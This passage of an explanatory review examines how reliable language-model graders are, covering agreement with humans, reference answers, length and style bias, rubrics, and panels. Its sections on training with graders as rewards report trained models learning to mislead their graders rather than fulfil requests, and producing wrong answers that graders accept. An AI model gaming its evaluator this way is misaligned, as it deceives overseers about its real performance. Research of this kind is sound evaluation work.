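### Ordinary conversation

Conversation between friends is a difficult test for a grader because a good contribution may be short, informal or incomplete. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, in *Style over Substance*, compared model graders' verdicts on conversations among several people with human verdicts, using Cohen's κ:

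κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Graders including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with humans only slightly more often than chance, with κ between 0.11 and 0.17. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a κ of 0.15 means they agreed 57.5% of the time. The models detected when a speaker went far off topic, but otherwise favored lines that sounded like an AI assistant over natural dialogue.

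A low κ alone does not prove that a grader is bad, since people may also disagree about conversation. In Wu and Aji's study, κ between experts and crowd workers was only 0.08. Samanta and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from their controlled tests, which identified the preference for the assistant's style. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) also reports weak agreement. In a sample of only 50 replies, Claude Opus 4.5's scores for intention and style had correlations of 0.34 and 0.35 with human ratings.

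### When do graders follow the content?

Graders do much better when the question is narrow and has a definite answer. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a study of how language models treat social groups, used Claude Opus 4.8 to label 720 answers as "equal", "privileged" or "marginalized". The model agreed with a human annotator on all but nine. The annotator couldn't see the model's labels but was one of the researchers and knew the study's hypotheses, so independent annotators still need to confirm the agreement.

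*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports similar accuracy for several newer models giving true-or-false verdicts. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 was right 100% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 99.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 96.8%. A longer prompt lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy to 83.5%, mainly because the model rejected answers it should have accepted.

In evaluating translation, too, the grader has a source text to check against. At WMT25, large language models agreed best with human raters on the ranking of systems. A grader choosing the better of two chat answers has much more freedom, because it has to decide how much accuracy matters compared with tone, length and detail. This freedom probably explains much of the difference between the good and bad results.

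Clear criteria don't remove every bias. According to a survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), graders have favoured the output of their own model family even when the criteria were fully objective. In some tests, they accepted up to half of the wrong answers.

### Human raters and the same bias

People often reward form as well. In Wu and Aji's experiment, both crowd workers and experts preferred longer answers, though GPT-4 had the strongest preference. The crowd workers hardly seemed to check facts. Even when they were asked to judge accuracy alone, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that attractive formatting and signs of authority, such as references, influence both people and models.

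This makes agreement with human preferences a poor test for bias towards form. In Feuer and colleagues' comparison, Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. Chatbot Arena's correlations with the two collections of tests with known answers were 0.65 and 0.68. The public's votes matched measured ability somewhat better than the grader did, but less closely than the two collections matched each other. The comparison covered only eight models, which is too few for precise results.

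The experts in Wu and Aji's study were a better check on the models than the crowd workers were. They rated answers with major factual errors at 892 and ungrammatical but correct answers at 1108, while the crowd workers rated the two almost equally. But the experts judged only 200 comparisons because their time cost more.

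## Which remedies carry over to model graders?

Researchers have tried most of the remedies for earlier metrics on model graders. Giving the grader a correct answer has worked best, at least for questions with only one correct answer. Correcting for style, scoring criteria separately, using panels of graders and using stronger graders have each helped in some tests and failed in others. Several of these remedies failed when developers used the grader's score to train a model.

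### Supplying a reference answer

Better references brought BLEU's scores closer to human ratings. Unlike BLEU, a model grader can work without a reference, but then it has to rely on what it learned in training.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested graders in three languages. Without a reference answer, the graders tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference answer to the prompt reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. Comparing a sample with human ratings showed that the changes were generally right.

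*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that model graders were reliable mainly on questions they could answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts then marked 1,200 answers by six language models as correct or incorrect. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, giving it its own answer as the reference lowered its agreement with the experts from a κ of 0.86 to 0.16.

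Even the worst grader was better than BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR at picking the correct answer when it had an expert's reference. Some graders that had no reference were no better than these overlap metrics. A small model with a reference could outperform GPT-4o without one.

A reference helps much stronger graders as well. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about research on solar cells, such as how many papers met a condition or what their median result was. They calculated the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of their answers were right. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each grader accepted.

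| Grader | With the correct answer | With retrieved material | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 25.6% | 58.0% |

Without the correct answer, Claude Opus 5.5 also rejected 30.7% of the right answers. Retrieved material hardly helped it, because eight passages can't show the median of results from hundreds of papers. When the two Qwen graders had neither the correct answer nor the retrieved material, they gave first place to the worst system, which answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

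A model can write the reference instead of a person. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had GPT-5.6 write one short answer per question and gave it to 14 decision models, which are inexpensive graders that return a probability without writing out reasoning. On JudgeBench, a test of whether graders can identify the correct answer, the reference raised the accuracy of a decision model called Jev from 82.3% to 91.4%. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when it graded the answers itself with reasoning. The method saves money because one expensive reference can be reused for many cheap verdicts, but it depends on the reference being correct.

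### When a reference does harm

Model-written references can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of GPT-4's references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions were incorrect or inconsistent. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, graders' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately falsified reference.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested this on the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two of the benchmarks, the rate at which the four graders accepted correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the opposite fault in general question answering, where graders often ignored a reference that conflicted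 with what they had learned in training. The type of question may explain the difference, since a model may have learned a country's capital in training but won't have learned the date on which a particular user wants to fly.

As with ROUGE, a reference can cause problems for model graders when there are many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked graders to find errors in news summaries. When the graders were shown the source article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

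For summaries, then, the more useful remedy is to compare the text with its source, as the faithfulness checks do. Kumar and colleagues tested three graders on a collection of claims with source documents. Without the source, the graders' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, little better than guessing. With it, their accuracy rose to between 0.775 and 0.795. Providing the source made much more difference than the choice of grader, even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

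### Correcting for length and style

BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the scores of short translations. Model graders often have the opposite problem, since many of them favour long answers. Length-controlled win rates, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, correct for this after the grading. A statistical model estimates how much length influenced the grader's choices, then calculates how often a system would have won if the answers had been equally long. In simplified form:

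log(p / (1 − p)) = q + b × d

Here p is the chance that the system's answer wins, d is the difference in length, b is the strength of the grader's preference for length, and q is the system's advantage when the lengths are equal. If a system wins 70% of its comparisons, the left side is 0.85. If length contributes 0.50 to that, q is the remaining 0.35 and the corrected win rate is 59%. The correction can also remove credit an answer deserves, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more.

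Recent graders still need this kind of correction. Subramanian found that when the worse answer in a pair was the more elaborate one, GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy and the decision models lost 12.9 to 33.1 points.

Soumik tried to reduce bias during grading, comparing nine procedures, including an ordinary prompt, on five graders. To check whether readers shared the graders' preference for Markdown, two people chose between Markdown and plain versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five graders picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. The check was very small, and Soumik was one of the two people.

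The table shows how often each grader's verdict matched a human verdict on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions. "Both orders" means the grader judged each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. "Combined" means the grader scored five criteria and reasoned step by step, again in both orders.

| Grader | Ordinary prompt | Both orders | Five criteria | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
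|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined procedure clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but made almost no difference to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two Gemini models, had the best result in the table.

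Closer agreement with people didn't mean less bias. Under the combined procedure, Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Claude also went from mildly preferring shorter answers to mildly preferring longer ones, and GPT-4o went from almost neutral about length to favouring longer answers. Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias the most, but it only lowered Claude's to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

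Judging in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on 200 pairs from another benchmark, LLMBar, in which one answer was plainly better. These pairs have no correct ties, so every conflict between the two verdicts counted as a mistake. But judging in only one order is also risky. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found severe position bias in two graders already in use, even though they gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated.

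### Splitting the grade into criteria

Expert error marking made human ratings of translations easier to check, and rubrics are supposed to do the same for model graders.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether graders treat grading criteria as separate. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto, four graders compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the two rankings of models had a rank correlation above 0.93. Some correlation is reasonable, since a good model may be both correct and safe. But completeness and conciseness often conflict, so near-identical rankings suggest that the graders were mostly scoring a general impression.

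The researchers also tried to predict each overall verdict from the five separate scores. If a grader always averaged the five, the scores would explain all the variation in its verdicts. The table shows how much of the variation the scores left unexplained.

| Grader | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% |
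| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The unexplained part isn't necessarily random, since it may reflect good reasons that none of the five criteria covered. But the criterion scores could easily mislead a developer who reads them to find out why a model lost. The benchmark's published rankings hide this problem because they use Elo-style ratings. When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgements into such ratings, the criteria seemed to explain almost everything. The graders are old, and the study covers only one benchmark.

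Criteria haven't helped stronger graders much in other tests either. In Soumik's comparison, adding five criteria changed agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 points. Subramanian gave the decision models a checklist of specific yes-or-no questions for each answer. On LLMBar, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points but rarely helped the five strongest.

Translation graders have done better with a different kind of division. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had graders mark the exact words that were wrong, rate the severity of each error, and judge accuracy and fluency separately. Three professional linguists had independently marked errors in the same 600 English-to-Russian translations. The table shows how well each method matched the linguists' marks, using F1 scores from 0 to 100.

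| Who marked the errors | F1 |
|---|---|
| XCOMET | 24.3 |
| GEMBA, with GPT-5.4 | 31.3 |
| Another expert linguist | 45.5 |
| New grader, with GPT-5.4 | 48.7 |
| New grader, combining three models | 52.1 |

The new grader matched the expert linguists at least as well as they matched each other, at about a twentieth of the cost. But the linguists were still better at predicting which of two translations another linguist would mark down more. Marking errors probably works better than scoring general qualities because each mark is a specific claim that can be checked. Anyone who knows both languages can tell whether a word is mistranslated, but it is much harder to say whether an answer deserves 3 or 4 out of 5 for completeness.

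### Using a stronger grader

Neural metrics were stronger than BLEU in many ways, but training against BLEURT still produced a system that answered with hotel reviews. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether graders that reason before scoring would work better as training targets.

The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" grader and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller graders to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. The researchers then used each small grader's scores as the reward for training a language model, and had the gold-standard grader score the trained model's answers to 1,000 new requests.

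With every grader that didn't use reasoning, the trained models eventually got almost perfect scores from the grader used in training, while their scores from the gold-standard grader fell. A larger grader only delayed the decline. Models trained with reasoning graders got higher and higher scores from the gold-standard grader too, with a rapid rise after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

The researchers then read about 100 outputs from one of these models, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It had consistently learned to mislead the grader instead of carrying out the request. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 scored the Llama model at 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3.

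Ordinary tests of the graders would not have predicted these results. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter grader with reasoning (0.88 against 0.86 on Krippendorff's α). Yet only training with the smaller grader produced models that the gold standard scored highly. Models exploited reasoning graders that had not learned from the large model's reasoning in much the same way as they exploited graders without reasoning. One possible explanation is that the small grader picked up the large model's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so both gave undeserved high scores to the same answers.

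Several other remedies failed in the same experiments:

- **Warnings in the prompt.** The researchers rewrote the gold-standard grader's instructions to describe the manipulation, and it still missed it.
- **Rubrics.** Criteria written for each request improved a non-reasoning grader's agreement with the gold standard, but models trained against it still learned to exploit it.
- **A penalty for drifting from the original model.** OpenAI's summarisation researchers had used one against the same problem in 2020. Here it didn't prevent the exploitation of graders without reasoning.
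- **Style control.** Arena-Hard can adjust its scores for length and formatting. After this adjustment, another manipulative model still scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, about level with o3.

### Panels, and graders that answer first

Combining several metrics improved the choice of translations, but a panel of model graders helps less when its members make the same mistakes.

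Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on primary-school maths problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The grader didn't see the correct answers, but Zhou used them to check the results. Let A be the share of answers that are correct, T the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

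acceptance rate = A × T + (1 − A) × F

Before training, the model answered 20.9% of questions correctly. The grader accepted 96.4% of its correct answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones, or 72% of all answers. Training raised the overall acceptance rate to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the model had become better at producing wrong answers that looked right to the grader.

Zhou then gave the answers to other graders. The table shows the share of wrong answers each grader accepted. The panel accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma graders all did.

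| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% |

Training against the panel didn't solve the problem either. Zhou had deliberately made the task hard by not letting the model show its working. When the model could write out its working, its accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was much smaller, at 9 to 13 points.

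Graders share errors even without such training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language models repeated Jev's mistakes on medical answers in 56% of their verdicts, twice the 28% expected if their errors were independent. Discussion may make graders more biased. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, 2025) found that biases increased sharply after graders debated an answer, whereas a separate grader that reviewed the others' judgements was more resistant. The combined translation grader shows that panels can still help when the models detect different errors.

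References helped panels too. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of three unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false claims when it had no references, and none when it had trusted ones.

Zhou found a substitute that needs no outside reference: the grader must commit to its own answer before using the one it is grading. This lowered the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. Simply telling it to recalculate the result hadn't worked, apparently because the answer in front of it influenced the calculation. If the grader works independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

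F ≤ 1 − the grader's own accuracy

The grader solved about 93% of these problems, so F could be at most 0.07. Used as the training reward, the method kept F at zero. But it requires questions with one definite answer that the grader can usually find. When the grader can't, it does poorly, as GPT-4o did on difficult finance questions when it used its own references.

### Where the comparison breaks down

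Model graders have some faults with no real equivalent in BLEU, such as being persuaded by arguments. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 graders that can also interpret images. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made the graders about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it, and deliberately persuasive wording had no greater effect than a plain justification. Graders accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once an explanation was added. Adding an explanation to a translation would usually lower its BLEU score, since most of the extra words wouldn't match the reference.

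The prompt also affects how well a model grader works. Popov and colleagues tried different prompts with GPT-5.2, and its F1 scores for finding translation errors ranged from 27.0 to 39.3. Longer instructions weren't always better, and careless examples gave worse results than no examples. SacreBLEU could standardise BLEU's settings, but a prompt that works for one grader may not work for another.

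Graders may also favour text like their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that models recognise and prefer their own output, and later work that traced this preference to how familiar a text is to the grader. Researchers could reduce BLEU's bias towards translationese by rewording the references, but that remedy doesn't carry over, because how familiar a text is to a grader depends on the grader's training.

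A model grader can check a claim, which a metric that counts matching words cannot do. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that had to find the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give enough information. A grader given only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

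A grader that can check a claim won't necessarily do so. In one of Zhou's tests, a small model accepted 45% of its own programs that had failed execution tests. Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the database queries behind some of the answers about solar cells, along with the query results. It noticed subtle mistakes, such as a query that calculated a mean when the question asked for a median. The share of wrong database answers it accepted fell from 46.6% to 26.0%. When it had the correct answer to compare against, the share was 0.8%.
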